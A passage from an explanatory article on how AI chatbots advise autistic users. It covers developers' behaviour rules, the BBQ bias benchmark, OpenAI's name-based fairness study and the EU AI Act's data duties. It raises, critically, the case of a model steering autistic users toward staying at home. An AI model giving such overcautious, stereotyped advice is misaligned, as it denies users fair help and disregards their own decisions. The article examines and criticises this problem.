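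These proposals remain largely untested. Wohn and colleagues did not build or test any of the designs. A fair trial would need to measure users' effort as well as the quality of the advice, because a setting that works well would still help few people if most users never found it.

### Developers' own rules and tests

The leading developers publish rules for how their models should behave, but these address the problem only in general terms. Anthropic asks Claude, in the constitution it published in January 2026, to respect people's right to make their own decisions, care about their long-term well-being and avoid unfounded assumptions about a user's age. In the 2025 versions of its Model Spec, OpenAI calls for consistent treatment of individuals and groups. These rules don't determine what a model should tell a tired autistic user about drinks after work, because respect for the user's decisions,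 concern for their well-being and consistent treatment could each support a different answer.

Developers also publish system cards, which are reports on the testing of new models. The 2025 system cards for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 included results from BBQ, which tests whether a model falls back on a stereotype when a short story doesn't contain the answer to a question. BBQ covers disability, but its questions are about characters in stories, so a model could get a perfect score and still advise autistic users to stay at home.

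An earlier OpenAI study came closer to testing how models treat their users. In 2024, its researchers compared ChatGPT's answers to the same requests from users with different names, and had another language model judge whether the differences reflected harmful stereotypes. They found no overall difference in quality between groups. Harmful stereotypes appeared in roughly 0.1 per cent of cases overall, and in up to about 1 per cent for some tasks with older models. Researchers could use the same method to compare users who do and do not disclose autism, if they also counted how often the model recommended each option.

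### The legal duty to use representative data

The European Union's AI Act requires the data behind high-risk AI systems to be relevant and sufficiently representative of the people the system is meant to be used on. This duty was originally due to apply to most such systems from August 2026, but EU lawmakers moved to postpone it to December 2027. High-risk uses include choosing job applicants, assessing students and deciding who gets credit or public benefits, so the duty would normally cover software that ranks disabled candidates' CVs. It would not cover a general chatbot that advises somebody about a party, because social advice is not on the high-risk list. Developers of general-purpose models have separate duties, including publishing a summary of their training content, but a summary can reveal a skewed sample without obliging anyone to correct it. The Act also bans systems that exploit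 a person's disability to distort their behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm, but overcautious advice would rarely meet that standard.
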